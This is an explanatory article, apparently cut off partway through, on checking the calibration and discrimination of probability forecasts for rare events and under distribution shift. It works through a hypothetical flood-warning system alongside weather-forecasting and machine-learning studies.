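# Checking forecast probabilities for rare events and changed conditions, and earning experts' trust in them

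## What a probability forecast claims and how to check it

A probability forecast gives the likelihood of an event, such as a 30% chance of rain tomorrow or a 4% chance that a hospital patient will develop sepsis by the evening. A forecast system is any model that produces such probabilities for future or unknown outcomes, whether it solves the equations of the atmosphere, fits a statistical curve to past cases or uses a neural network trained on data. Meteorologists, clinicians and risk managers use these probabilities to decide whether to issue warnings, order tests or set capital aside.

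A single probability forecast is almost impossible to refute. If the forecast gives a 30% chance of rain, neither rain nor a dry day is surprising. People can tell a good forecasting system from a bad one only by comparing a long run of its forecasts with what happened. They lack a long run when the event is rare or when conditions have changed from those in the data behind the system, and the forecast often matters most in those cases. The experts who use the forecast also have to trust it. The *Forecaster User Guide* from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which supplies global forecasts to national weather services, says, "A good forecast that is not trusted is a worthless forecast." Trusting a bad forecast can also do harm, so experts need a way to tell good forecasts from bad ones.

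### Probabilities, distributions and ensembles

A hypothetical system warns a river town of floods. Over several years it has issued 10,000 forecasts, each giving the probability of a flood at one gauge on one day, and a flood occurred in 100 of those cases. The base rate, or overall frequency of the event, is therefore 1%. For simplicity, the system only issues probabilities of 0.2%, 5% and 40%.

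Many systems produce a predictive distribution, which assigns a probability to every range of outcomes. A forecast of tomorrow's peak river level might give a 50% chance of a peak below 1.8 metres, a 90% chance of one below 2.6 metres and a 99% chance of one below 3.5 metres. If the bank is 3.5 metres high, the forecast chance of a flood is 1%.

Weather centres usually obtain the distribution from an ensemble, a set of forecasts for the same case whose spread expresses the uncertainty. ECMWF starts each member of its ensemble from slightly different initial data. The members drift apart faster in some weather situations than in others, so their spread indicates how predictable the atmosphere is that day. If 20 members out of 50 put the river over the bank, the raw probability of a flood is 40%. Whether to believe that number depends on whether the ensemble is reliable. Rodwell (2017), a scientist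 at ECMWF, explains that in a reliable ensemble the truth behaves like one more member. The average error over many start dates should therefore equal the average spread, and forecasters can test whether it does.

### Calibration, discrimination and sharpness

Forecasts are calibrated when their stated probabilities match how often the events happen. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2020) defines calibration over a series of past forecasts. Among all cases given a probability of about 0.80, the event should have happened about 80% of the time. Meteorologists call this reliability.

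Calibration alone is easy to achieve. *The Manokhin Probability Matrix* (2026) points out that a model that predicts the base rate for every case is well calibrated but cannot tell one case from another. If floods occur on 1% of days, a forecast of 1% every day is right on average, but it doesn't help anyone decide when to move their car. It lacks discrimination (meteorologists also speak of resolution), which is the degree to which forecasts separate the cases in which the event happens from those in which it does not.

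Discrimination is usually shown with a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) pairs this curve with a calibration diagram because the two address different qualities. Each point on the curve represents a probability threshold for raising the alarm, and shows the share of events the alarm catches against the share of non-events on which it sounds. An alarm at 40% catches 33 of the town's 100 floods and sounds on 1.7% of the days without one. Lowering the threshold to 5% catches 73 floods and raises the false alarm rate to 9.4%. The area under the full curve is 0.83, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect separation. ECMWF's *Using Verification Metrics alongside the Forecast* gives an area of 0.859 for forecasts of unusually low temperatures in Europe 5 to 11 days ahead, and 0.593 at 19 to 32 days.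 The curve depends only on the order of the forecast probabilities, so halving them all would leave it unchanged, and a good ROC area is therefore no evidence of calibration.

Sharpness is how concentrated the forecasts are. Narrow predictive distributions are sharp, and so are event probabilities far from the base rate. Unlike the other two qualities, sharpness can be measured without knowing the outcomes. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, proposed the rule that most of the field now follows, which is to make forecasts as sharp as possible, subject to calibration. Calibration comes first because anyone can make a forecast sharper by overstating its certainty. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (2026) checks calibration separately from overall scores because a model can score well by becoming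 sharper but less well calibrated.

### The reliability diagram

To see calibration, sort the forecasts into groups by the probability issued, count how often the event happened in each group, and plot the observed frequency against the forecast probability. Points on the diagonal mean perfect calibration. A point below the diagonal marks over-forecasting, in which the event happened less often than the forecasts implied, and a point above it marks under-forecasting. The flood system's diagram has three points:

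| Forecast probability | Cases | Floods implied by the forecasts | Floods observed | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 9,000 | 18 | 27 | 0.3% |
| 5% | 800 | 40 | 40 | 5% |
| 40% | 200 | 80 | 33 | 16.5% |
| All | 10,000 | 138 | 100 | 1% |

The middle group lies on the diagonal. The lowest group lies only slightly above it, but floods were 1.5 times as common as the forecasts implied. The top group lies far below the diagonal, because floods followed about one in six of the 40% forecasts.

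Overconfidence of this kind, with low probabilities too low and high ones too high, is common. ECMWF describes it as a line shallower than the diagonal, crossing it near the event's long-run frequency. In the example in *Reliability and sharpness diagrams*, from the Met Office, the British national weather service, an event forecast at 65% happens about 55% of the time. Heavy rain is closer to the flood case. *Radar Maxima* (2025) compares forecasts with 2024 records from 399 stations. The raw ensemble forecasts are markedly too high at probabilities above 5%, and the paper's new area-based forecasts are better but still too high.

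A reliability diagram can also mislead when a point is based on few forecasts. In one of ECMWF's examples, for rain six days ahead, forecasts of a 90% chance of more than 1 mm came true only 60% of the time, while forecasts of a 90% chance of more than 20 mm came true 80% of the time. The heavier rain looks better predicted, but so few forecasts of it reached 90% that ECMWF advises very low confidence in that point. Reliability diagrams therefore normally include a small histogram of the number of forecasts in each group.

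When a system issues many different forecast values, grouping them into bins also causes problems. Dimitriadis and colleagues drew diagrams for one set of rain forecasts at Niamey, in Niger, using 9, 10 and then 11 equal bins, and the three diagrams looked drastically different. Their solution is to set the bins from the data with an algorithm called pool-adjacent-violators. It sorts the forecasts from lowest to highest and, wherever the observed frequency falls as the forecast rises, merges neighbouring forecasts until the frequencies never decrease. The resulting groups are the bins. Applied to the ECMWF ensemble at Niamey, the algorithm merged all forecasts from about 40% to 81% into a single bin, in which rain fell 48.1% of the time. Within that range, a higher forecast did not usefully indicate a higher chance of rain. The method assumes that higher forecasts should go with higher observed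 frequencies, which few forecasters would dispute.

### The Brier score and its parts

People who compare systems want a number as well as a picture. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability p and the outcome y, where y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

BS = (1/N) Σ (p − y)²

A lower Brier score is better. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability, so hedging or exaggerating does not improve the score on average. In the flood example, each of the 33 floods after a 40% forecast adds (0.4 − 1)² = 0.36 to the total, and each of the 167 dry days in that group adds 0.4² = 0.16. The 40% group therefore adds 38.6, the 5% group 38.0 and the 0.2% group 26.9. Dividing the total of about 103.5 by 10,000 gives a Brier score of 0.01035.

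That figure blends calibration with discrimination. The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 how to separate them. Write n for the number of cases in a group, f for the frequency of the event in that group, p for the group's forecast and b for the base rate. Then

BS = b(1 − b) − (1/N) Σ n(f − b)² + (1/N) Σ n(f − p)²

where the sums run over the groups.

- The first term is uncertainty, the difficulty of the problem itself, which no forecaster can change. Here it is 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.00990.
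- The second is discrimination, and it lowers the score. It grows as the groups' frequencies move away from the base rate, and comes to 0.00065.
- The third is miscalibration, the squared gap between forecast and frequency. It comes to 0.00111, nearly all of it from the 200 forecasts of 40%.

Apart from rounding, 0.00990 − 0.00065 + 0.00111 equals the flood system's score of 0.01035. A constant forecast of 1% has no discrimination and no miscalibration, so it scores 0.00990. The flood system separates cases well, with floods 55 times as frequent in its top group as in its bottom one, but its miscalibration makes it score worse than the constant forecast. If the forecast for each of the three groups had matched its observed flood frequency, the score would have been 0.00925, better than the constant.

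Real forecasting systems can also score worse than a constant forecast. Dimitriadis and colleagues found that the ECMWF ensemble's forecasts of daily rain at Niamey in the 2016 wet season scored 0.266, worse than the 0.244 for a constant forecast. The ensemble's discrimination improved its score by 0.044, but its miscalibration worsened it by 0.066. A simple statistical model trained on past data scored 0.206. The sample was 86 forecasts for one city, in a region where rain is notoriously hard to predict, so the result doesn't show how the ensemble performs elsewhere.

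Murphy's split is exact when a system issues only a few distinct values, as the flood system does. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) cautions that sorting continuous forecasts into bins gives an exact split only of the binned forecasts' score, which generally differs from the score of the forecasts people received.

### Checking a whole distribution

A predictive distribution needs a different check, because each forecast is a curve and each outcome is a single number. The probability integral transform (PIT) turns the pair into one value, the forecast probability of an outcome at or below the one observed. If the forecast gave an 80% chance that a river would peak below 2.4 metres and it then peaked at 2.4 metres, the PIT value is 0.8. If the forecasts are calibrated, outcomes fall in the lowest tenth of the distribution a tenth of the time, and likewise for each other tenth,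 so a histogram of PIT values is flat.

Gneiting and colleagues describe the shapes a histogram can take when it isn't flat. A U shape means that outcomes fall too often in the extremes of the forecast distributions, usually because the distributions are too narrow. A hump in the middle means they are too wide, and a triangle suggests bias in one direction. The equivalent for an ensemble is the rank histogram, which records where each outcome ranks by size among the members. With 50 members there are 51 possible ranks, and each should come up equally often. *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (2026) reduces the departure from flatness to a single index to rank competing forecasts. *Forecasting* (2020) advises choosing the number of bars carefully when the test set is small.

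Correct forecasts produce a flat histogram, but less informative or wrong forecasts can produce one too. Gneiting and colleagues simulated 10,000 days, drawing each day's outcome from a bell curve with variance 1 and a centre that changed from day to day. An ideal forecaster knew the centre and issued that exact curve, while a second ignored it and issued the same broad long-run distribution every day. Both produced flat histograms, and about 90% of outcomes fell within each forecaster's 90% intervals. But the ideal forecaster's intervals were sharper, averaging 3.29 units wide compared with 4.65 for the second. A third forecaster, modelled on an example by the meteorologist Thomas Hamill, randomly issued a forecast that was centred half a unit too high, centred half a unit too low, or too wide. Every forecast was wrong, but the histogram still looked flat because the errors cancelled out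 when the forecasts were pooled.

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which extends the Brier score to a whole distribution, did rank the ideal forecaster first. Such cancellation is a particular worry for extremes, since thousands of ordinary days can hide a failure on the few wettest ones. Tail calibration applies the same check only to outcomes beyond a high threshold. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) notes that for some methods, "calibrated" instead means that a forecast's intervals contain the outcome at a guaranteed rate, which has no direct link to a flat PIT histogram.

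### Three ways the data can change

All these checks use past cases, so their results carry over to new cases only if the new cases resemble the old ones. A difference between the data used to build a system and the data it receives in use is called distribution shift. With x for the inputs and y for the outcome, *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) distinguishes three kinds of shift by what changes and what stays fixed.

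A shift in inputs, or covariate shift, changes how often each x occurs but not the chance of y for any given x. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime pictures and used at night. For the flood system, an example might be a storm heavier than any in its records. Such a storm would also be an out-of-distribution input, meaning one unlike anything in the training data.

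A shift in base rate, also called label shift or prior probability shift, changes how common the outcome is but not what cases of each kind look like. Raschka, in *Machine Learning Q and AI*, describes a spam filter trained on mail that is half spam and then used on mail that is one-tenth spam. The filter's probabilities are then wrong, and Bayes' rule gives the size of the error. A message rated 80% likely to be spam had odds of 4 to 1 in the training mail; the new mix divides those odds by nine, which leaves a probability of 31%. A classifier can be perfectly calibrated on its original data and still need correction, as *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) shows.

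In the third kind, concept shift, the relation between input and outcome changes, so the same x now carries a different chance of y. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, in Dive into Deep Learning, gives the example of names for soft drinks, which differ across the United States. In a medical example from *dashi* (2026), a patient with the same readings may move from one category to the other when hospitals adopt a new definition of sepsis. New paving upstream of the town could make the same rainfall raise the river higher. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) considers this the hardest kind of shift for any learned model, because the change happens outside anything the model could have learned from.

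These categories fit some fields better than others. Diseases cause symptoms, so a doctor can reasonably imagine an outbreak that makes a disease more common without changing its symptoms. Today's atmosphere causes tomorrow's rain, and *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) calls the idea of a pure base-rate shift incoherent for weather. If the town starts to flood twice as often, either the storms or the river's response to them has changed.

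### The order of the work

Anyone deciding whether the town should rely on its system has to start by counting events, because the row of the table that counts against the system rests on 33 floods, which limits how firm any conclusion from it can be. The next step is to choose the scores, and that choice can reverse the result. The logarithmic score penalises a forecast by minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, and on this score the flood system beats the constant 1%, scoring 0.046 against 0.056 (lower is again better). The third step is to test the system under changed conditions, and the fourth is to repair the probabilities that fail those tests. Only then are the forecasts worth showing to the forecasters on duty, who need checks they can make for themselves. The last step is to measure the forecasters' reliance, meaning what they do with a forecast, however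 much they say they trust it. Reliance is appropriate when they follow the good forecasts and override the bad ones.

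## Why calibration fails for rare events and unfamiliar inputs

When the flood system forecast a 40% chance of flooding, floods followed 16.5% of the time, and when it forecast 0.2%, they followed 0.3% of the time. Errors like these can come from how the model was trained, from the size or spread of an ensemble, or from changes in the world since the training data ended. The remedy depends on the cause, which the pattern of errors in a reliability table often helps narrow down.

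### Training losses and rare cases

Developers fit a forecast model by adjusting its parameters to minimise a loss, usually an average score over all the training cases. Common cases dominate that average. Correcting the flood system's bottom row would lower the Brier score by less than 0.01%, while correcting the top row would lower it by 11%. Training on the Brier score could therefore do almost nothing to correct the bottom row, even though 27 of the 100 floods were in that row.

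A strictly proper score is one that only the true distribution can minimise on average. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues, 2025) explains that minimising any such score recovers the true distribution, including its tail, given plenty of data and a model that can match that distribution under some setting of its parameters. Which of these scores is used as the training loss should not matter under those conditions. Real models usually can't match the true distribution, so the fitted model is a compromise that favours common outcomes.

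Wessel and colleagues forecast wind speeds three days ahead at 124 UK weather stations. They trained three kinds of model to minimise the CRPS, from a simple bell-curve formula to a neural network that generates sample outcomes, and tested them on data from the following 15 months. The simplest model looked well calibrated over all wind speeds. But above 12.5 metres per second, roughly the top 2.5% of the training observations, its forecast tail was too light, meaning that winds that passed that speed tended to be stronger than the forecasts implied. In a reliability table for a very strong wind, this would appear as an event that happens more often than forecast. The more flexible models also failed the calibration test for winds above that speed.

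The simplest model could fit either common or strong winds, but not both at once. Adding a penalty for tail miscalibration to its loss improved its tail calibration by 65%, but raised its overall calibration error by 187%, from a low starting level, and worsened its CRPS by about 5%.

### Forecasts of the average outcome

Many models output a single value instead of a probability, and developers often train them to minimise the mean squared error. The forecast that minimises this error is the conditional mean, the average of all the outcomes that could follow from the same inputs, so it is less extreme than the highest and lowest of them.

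Suppose a storm has a 10% chance of hitting the town's catchment. The river will peak at 4.5 metres if it hits and 1.5 metres if it misses. The conditional mean is 0.1 × 4.5 + 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.8 metres, which is slightly above the peak if the storm misses and far below it if the storm hits. Yet forecasting 1.8 metres gives the lowest expected squared error, 0.81, compared with 0.90 for 1.5 metres and 8.1 for 4.5 metres. A single-value forecast chosen this way will not exceed the height of the 3.5-metre bank unless the chance of a hit exceeds two-thirds.

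Forecasters can turn a single predicted value into a probability by centring a bell curve on it and setting the curve's width from past errors. In this example, the predicted value is 1.8 metres and the standard deviation of the errors is 0.9 metres, which gives a 3% chance of a flood, but the true chance is 10%. In a reliability table, floods would therefore be more common than forecast in the low-probability rows, and the high-probability rows would be nearly empty.

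In *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting*, Almeida, Otero and colleagues (2026) added randomness to Aardvark Weather, a neural network that forecasts directly from raw observations, to produce an ensemble of 49 forecasts instead of one. They measured relative economic value, which is 0 for a user who relies on long-run averages and 1 for a user with perfect forecasts. For unusually high or low values ten days ahead, the single forecast's best value was 0.07 and the ensemble's was 0.32. Averaging explains only part of the difference. The extra training also made the ensemble's mean more accurate, and no single forecast suits users with different costs and losses.

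### Ensembles with few members or too little spread

The raw probabilities from a 50-member ensemble are multiples of 2%, so they can never equal the town's base rate of 1%. Suppose the true chance of a flood is 1% on each of 10,000 days, and each member independently shows a flood with that probability. On about 6,050 of those days, no member shows a flood and the raw forecast is 0%, yet about 60 of the 100 expected floods occur on those days. On about 900 days, two or more members show a flood and the forecast is 4% or higher. The ensemble would look overconfident through chance alone, because the reliability table would have floods in the 0% row and too few in every other row.

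Too narrow a spread does more damage, and the damage grows with distance from the centre of the forecast. Suppose a forecast centres on a peak of 2 metres and the true uncertainty is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.6 metres. The chance of topping the 3.5-metre bank is then about 1 in 160, and a 50-member ensemble with the right spread has a 27% chance of including at least one flood. If the spread is only 60% as wide, each member's chance of showing a flood falls to about 1 in 65,000, and the chance that any of the 50 shows one is below 0.1%, so almost every such flood would be counted in the 0% row.

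A real ensemble can have a spread only 60% of the right size. In a reliable ensemble, the ratio of spread to error is close to 1. Almeida and colleagues found that the Aardvark ensemble's average ratio was 0.60 at the start of the forecast, when all the spread came from seven versions of the initial state. The ratio was 1.03 a day ahead, when a second source of randomness also contributed, and 0.93 at ten days.

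Extra spread in an ensemble helps only if the members vary in the right way. Hu, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving sources of uncertainty in AI weather forecasting*, built a 48-member ensemble by combining eight sets of model parameters with six perturbations of the atmosphere. For Typhoons Mawar and Khanun in 2023, both sources of variation under-represented parts of the strongest early intensification. In a subset of cyclone forecasts that the researchers selected to study the contrast, perturbing the atmosphere gave more accurate storm tracks than varying the parameters, despite spreading them less.

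### A changed base rate

A change in the base rate can make a model's probabilities wrong, as it did for the spam filter. The correction from Bayes' rule works in odds, which are the probability of the event divided by the probability that it does not happen:

odds given the inputs = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds come from the base rate. The likelihood ratio is how much more often those inputs occur in cases with the event than in cases without it. If the ratio stays the same while the base rate changes, dividing the new equation by the old one removes the ratio and leaves

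new odds = old odds × (new prior odds / old prior odds)

Suppose a model trained where the base rate was 1% forecasts a probability of 30% in a setting where the base rate is 0.1%. The old odds are 0.30/0.70 = 0.429. The prior odds fall from 1/99 to 1/999, a factor of 0.099. The new odds are 0.429 × 0.099 = 0.0425, which is a probability of about 4%. Without the correction, the 30% row of the reliability table would show the event happening in about one case in 25.

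A changed base rate multiplies the odds in every row by the same factor, so the forecasts are all wrong in the same direction. If the event has become rarer, they are all too high. Some of the flood system's forecasts are too high and others are too low, so a changed base rate alone can't explain the errors.

The formula assumes that only the base rate has changed, so days with floods still look like earlier days with floods, and days without floods like earlier days without them. Suppose floods had doubled only because heavy storms had become more common, while the river responded to each storm as before. The forecasts already use rain as an input, so they would still be right, and the correction would count the extra storms twice. Tasche (2025), in *Recalibrating Binary Probabilistic Classifiers*, derives a partial check on the assumption. If the assumption holds, the ROC area is the same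 before and after the change, so a real change in the area rules the assumption out.

Tasche's main application is credit risk. A bank may have an estimate of the share of its current borrowers who will default, but it won't know which ones until later. Many adjustments can make the average forecast match that share. The simplest is to multiply every probability by the same number, but if the default rate rises from 1% to 5%, a 30% forecast becomes 150%. The odds formula gives 69%. Its results can never exceed 100%, which is one reason it is popular in credit risk. However, the individual probabilities can still be wrong when their average is right.

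### Rebalanced training data

Developers often change the base rate in the training data themselves. If 1% of patients have a disease, a model that labels every patient healthy is 99% accurate but useless. Developers commonly respond by training on equal numbers of cases with and without the event. Undersampling randomly discards cases without the event, while oversampling duplicates cases with it. The synthetic minority oversampling technique (SMOTE) creates artificial cases of the event by interpolating between real ones.

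Balancing data with a 1% base rate raises the prior odds from 1/99 to 1, so it multiplies the odds behind every forecast by 99. If developers balanced the flood data in this way, a model that separated the town's days into the same three groups would produce roughly these forecasts:

| Observed frequency | Cases | Forecast after balancing | Floods implied | Floods observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
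| 0.3% | 9,000 | 23% | 2,070 | 27 |
| 5% | 800 | 84% | 670 | 40 |
| 16.5% | 200 | 95% | 190 | 33 |
| All | 10,000 | | 2,930 | 100 |

Simulations agree closely with this arithmetic. In *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022) fitted logistic regressions, a standard statistical model for probabilities, to simulated patients in 24 scenarios. They measured the calibration intercept, which is the average correction needed to the logarithm of the forecast odds and is negative when forecasts are too high. At a 1% event rate, the typical intercept was close to zero without balancing, while all three balancing methods produced typical intercepts of −4.5 or lower, compared with the −4.6 implied by the factor of 99.

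Balancing did not improve discrimination either. In the same paper's data on ovarian tumours, the ROC area was 0.79 to 0.80 with or without it. Balancing raised the share of cancers detected at a 50% threshold from about 30% to about 70%, but lowering the threshold on the original model had much the same effect without changing the probabilities.

Later studies found the same pattern in other kinds of model. Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping the Balance*, retrained models on ten clinical datasets covering 605,842 patients. Depending on the method, balancing raised the typical Brier score by 0.029 to 0.080, and no method systematically improved the ROC area. For undiagnosed diabetes, which affected 4% of people in the data, undersampling left one model's ROC area at 0.83 but raised its Brier score from 0.027 to 0.184. The one exception on ROC area was low blood sugar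 in intensive care, where undersampling raised it from 0.88 to 0.91, though the Brier score rose from 0.016 to 0.118. The researchers tested only balancing to equal class sizes, so milder balancing might do less harm.

The odds formula can correct for undersampling but not for SMOTE. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) attributes this to SMOTE's artificial cases, which change what the rare class looks like as well as how common it is. On data with 70 common cases for every rare one, undersampling raised the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.008 to 0.395. ECE is the average gap between stated probability and observed frequency across bins, weighted by the number of cases in each. SMOTE raised it by an average of only 0.009 across five datasets. The paper attributes the damage from undersampling largely to the small training sets that remain. The formula's success suggests that the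 changed base rate also played a large part, because correcting for the base rate would not repair damage from small samples.

Evidence is mixed on whether general recalibration methods correct the miscalibration caused by balancing data. They removed it in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, and they brought nearly all the calibration intercepts back to about zero in the study by van den Goorbergh and colleagues. But *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), a review, cites 2025 simulations with machine-learning models in which recalibration did not always work. Developers still balance their data. In *Explainable machine learning for predicting in-hospital mortality in acute heart failure*, a study from Vietnam, every model overestimated the risk of death after balancing, and the best Brier score was 0.085, worse than the 0.083 for a constant forecast. These figures are rough because the test set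 contained only 13 deaths.

### A changed relation between inputs and outcomes

When the relation between the inputs and the outcome changes, as with new paving upstream of the town, the errors can form any pattern in a reliability table. If the paving matters only in heavy rain, forecasts on those days become too low and the rest stay correct. If some changes raise the risk and others lower it, the errors may cancel within a row.

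No formula can correct this without new outcomes, because the inputs don't reveal the change. Rain gauges would record the same rainfall whether or not anyone had paved the hillside. Even knowing the new overall flood rate is not enough. Suppose that 80 of the original 100 floods came on 1,000 days of heavy rain and 20 on the other 9,000 days, and that the total later doubles to 200 over the same number of days with the same rainfall. Faster runoff might have raised the number on heavy-rain days to 180, or a blocked culvert might have raised the number on the other days to 120. The chance of a flood on a day of heavy rain is 18% in the first case and 8% in the second, and telling the two apart requires records of which days flooded. Tasche describes the general problem that a known base rate and known inputs do not determine the relation between inputs and outcomes.

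### Confidence far from the training data

A forecast system should become less certain when its inputs are unlike anything in its training data, but many neural networks become more certain. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved this for a large family of classifiers, models that assign inputs to classes such as "flood" and "no flood".

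These networks consist of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero for a negative input and pass a positive input through unchanged. Because each unit is linear on either side of zero, the network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every class score changes linearly with the input. Any input, if scaled up far enough, enters a region that extends forever. From there on, for almost every direction, the gap between the highest class score and the next grows linearly with distance from zero. The network's last step, the softmax function, converts the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them, so the probability of the top class approaches 100%.

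The winning class depends on the slopes in that outer region. Suppose that in the town's records deep snow went with a low risk of floods because the water stayed frozen. A network might have learned log odds of flooding that start at −2 and fall by 0.03 for every centimetre of snow. At 100 cm, the deepest snow on record, it would predict a flood probability of 0.7%. At 300 cm it would predict about 1 in 60,000, although nobody has seen what happens when that much snow melts. Such extreme predictions would fall in the rows of a reliability table nearest 0% and 100%, but the table would not show the problem if the test set came from the old records, because they contain no such cases.

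The theorem requires that no two classes' scores change in exactly the same way in the outer region, which is nearly always true of trained networks. Temperature scaling, a common repair that divides all the scores by a constant, doesn't help because the gap still grows without limit. The problem comes from the network's design. Hein and colleagues also proved that classifiers whose scores fade with distance from the training examples give nearly equal probabilities to all classes for inputs far enough away.

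The theorem does not establish how far is far enough, and it applies directly only to unbounded inputs. Pixel brightness and snow depth both have limits, so experiments are needed to establish how confidence behaves within them.

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) was the first large comparison of how methods for estimating uncertainty perform when inputs change. The researchers trained image classifiers on ordinary photographs and tested them on copies with 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, each at five strengths. They also tested models for text and for clicks on advertisements. Accuracy and calibration both worsened with every method as the distortion grew. Good calibration on ordinary test data usually did not carry over to the changed data. Temperature scaling worked well for small shifts but did worse than other methods as the shifts grew,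 and on the advertising data it gave a worse Brier score than no adjustment. Ensembles of separately trained networks performed best under these shifts on most tasks, and five networks gave most of the benefit.

*Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that the calibration of current image classifiers stayed much more stable under distortion than that of older ones. Their calibration error was even lower on a new set of test photographs than on the familiar ones. This would happen if the models were underconfident on familiar images, because harder images would lower their accuracy towards their stated confidence. If that is the reason, a larger shift could reverse the improvement.

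Results on satellite images are less encouraging. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested geospatial foundation models, which learn from large archives of satellite data before developers adapt them to particular tasks. Under moderate artificial cloud, one group of models had an ECE of 0.400 before temperature scaling and 0.403 after scaling fitted to clear images. Ensembles were less dependable than in the 2019 experiments. For one model, an ensemble lowered the ECE by 0.026 under moderate cloud but raised it by 0.027 under the heaviest cloud.

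Language models face a similar problem when they estimate how likely their answers are to be correct. *CALIBER* (2026) trained models to state better-calibrated confidence on mathematics problems. The improvement carried over to science and trivia questions, but gaps between confidence and accuracy remained. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) estimates confidence from how often a model's answers agree. One version, which also used the probabilities the model assigns to its words, was well calibrated on familiar data but did worse than those probabilities alone on a different kind of mathematics problem. Another version did better on unfamiliar data, and across languages it cut the ECE from 0.14 to 0.08. Calibration under shift has improved for some models and tasks, but good results on familiar data do not guarantee good calibration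 after a shift.

### What more data would cure

Researchers commonly divide uncertainty into a part that comes from the variability of the world, which more data can't reduce, and a part that comes from the model, which more data or a better design can. Calibration failures don't fit neatly into these two parts. If a storm has a 10% chance of hitting the catchment, a forecast of 10% is calibrated, even though more data may not make the outcome any more certain. Some model errors also persist no matter how much data the model receives.

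If the problem is a shortage of examples, another decade of records from the same river under the same conditions would help. With those records, a model flexible enough to represent the tail could estimate it better, and undersampling would leave more cases to learn from. Adding ensemble members makes coarse probabilities finer, and with 500 members the steps shrink to 0.2%. But if the spread is still 60% of the right width, the chance that any of the 500 shows the flood in the earlier example is below 1%.

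More records would not fix a model whose assumed curve has the wrong tail, and they would only confirm 1.8 metres as the average of 1.5 and 4.5. Balancing a larger dataset would still multiply the odds by 99. Forecasters need to estimate the new base rate if it has changed, and they need outcomes from after the change if the river itself is different. Adding more records from before the paving would make the forecasts worse, because those records would outweigh the few from after it.

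Whether collecting more data helps with inputs far from the training data depends on how long one can wait. A heavy storm with a 1% chance of occurring in any year has about a 10% chance of appearing in ten years of records and a 63% chance in a hundred. A long enough record would contain such storms, but the river and the climate may change before then.

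## How many events a check needs

Before scoring a forecast, it helps to calculate whether the existing records contain enough events to test it. The calculation is short, and it often shows that there are too few events to detect a forecast that is wrong by a factor of two.

### When no event has happened

Suppose a system rated 3,000 days as safe and no floods occurred on those days. The risk on such days may still be above zero. If each day independently has a chance p of a flood, the chance of no floods in n days is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that keeps this chance at 5% or more is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This value is the 95% upper bound on the daily risk, and for 3,000 days it is about 0.1%.

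Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to doctors who read reports of zero complications. No deaths in 100 operations, for example, is compatible with a true death rate of up to 3%. A statistics note from the University of York uses 2.5% instead of 5%. This gives the upper end of an ordinary two-sided interval and raises the bound to about 3.7/n.

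With either version, 3,000 days without a flood are too few to distinguish a forecast of 0.05% from one of 0.005%. Lowering the bound to 0.01% would take 30,000 such days, or 82 years of daily forecasts.

### When some events have happened

A binomial interval gives the range of true rates that are compatible with an observed count. If the true rate were at the lower end of the exact 95% interval, a count at least as high as the observed one would occur only 2.5% of the time. If it were at the upper end, a count at least as low would be equally rare. In the flood system's top group, 33 floods followed 200 forecasts of 40%, and the interval runs from 11.6% to 22.4%. Those forecasts were clearly too high, but 200 cases are too few to show whether the true rate is nearer 12% or 22%. The middle group's forecasts looked perfect, with 40 floods in 800 cases, but the interval still runs from about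 3.6% to 6.8%.

Analysts can also calculate a test's power, which is its chance of detecting an error of a given size. Let p₀ be the claimed rate and p₁ the true one. Suppose the test is one-sided, wrongly rejects a correct forecast 5% of the time and should catch the error 80% of the time. The number of independent cases it needs is roughly

n = [1.645 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²

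It takes about 800 cases to tell a true rate of 2% from a claimed 1%, and about 8,000 to tell 0.2% from 0.1%. In both examples, the expected number of events is 8 under the claimed rate and 16 under the true rate, so the number of events matters much more than the number of forecasts. The formula slightly underestimates the cases needed because real counts are whole numbers. With 800 cases, an exact test would reject the claimed 1% if there were 14 or more events, which happens about 73% of the time when the true rate is 2%. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 900 cases.

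Detecting smaller errors takes far more data. For rare events, detecting a rate 50% above the claimed one takes enough cases that about 29 events would be expected at the claimed rate. Detecting an excess of 20% takes about 165 expected events, and an excess of 10% takes about 640.

The flood system's lowest group had a forecast of 0.2% and an observed rate of 0.3%. Detecting an excess of that size takes about 14,300 independent cases. The group has 9,000, which gives the check a power of about 60%, or about a 40% chance of missing such an error. The town could have calculated this before looking at any outcomes.

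### Events that come in clusters

The lowest group's forecasts implied 18 floods, and 27 occurred. If the cases are independent and the forecasts are right, the chance of 27 or more is about 3%. This is some evidence that the forecasts are too low, but it is weaker than the 3% suggests, partly because the town examined three groups. Even if the forecasts for all three are right, the chance that at least one group fails a 5% test is up to 14%.

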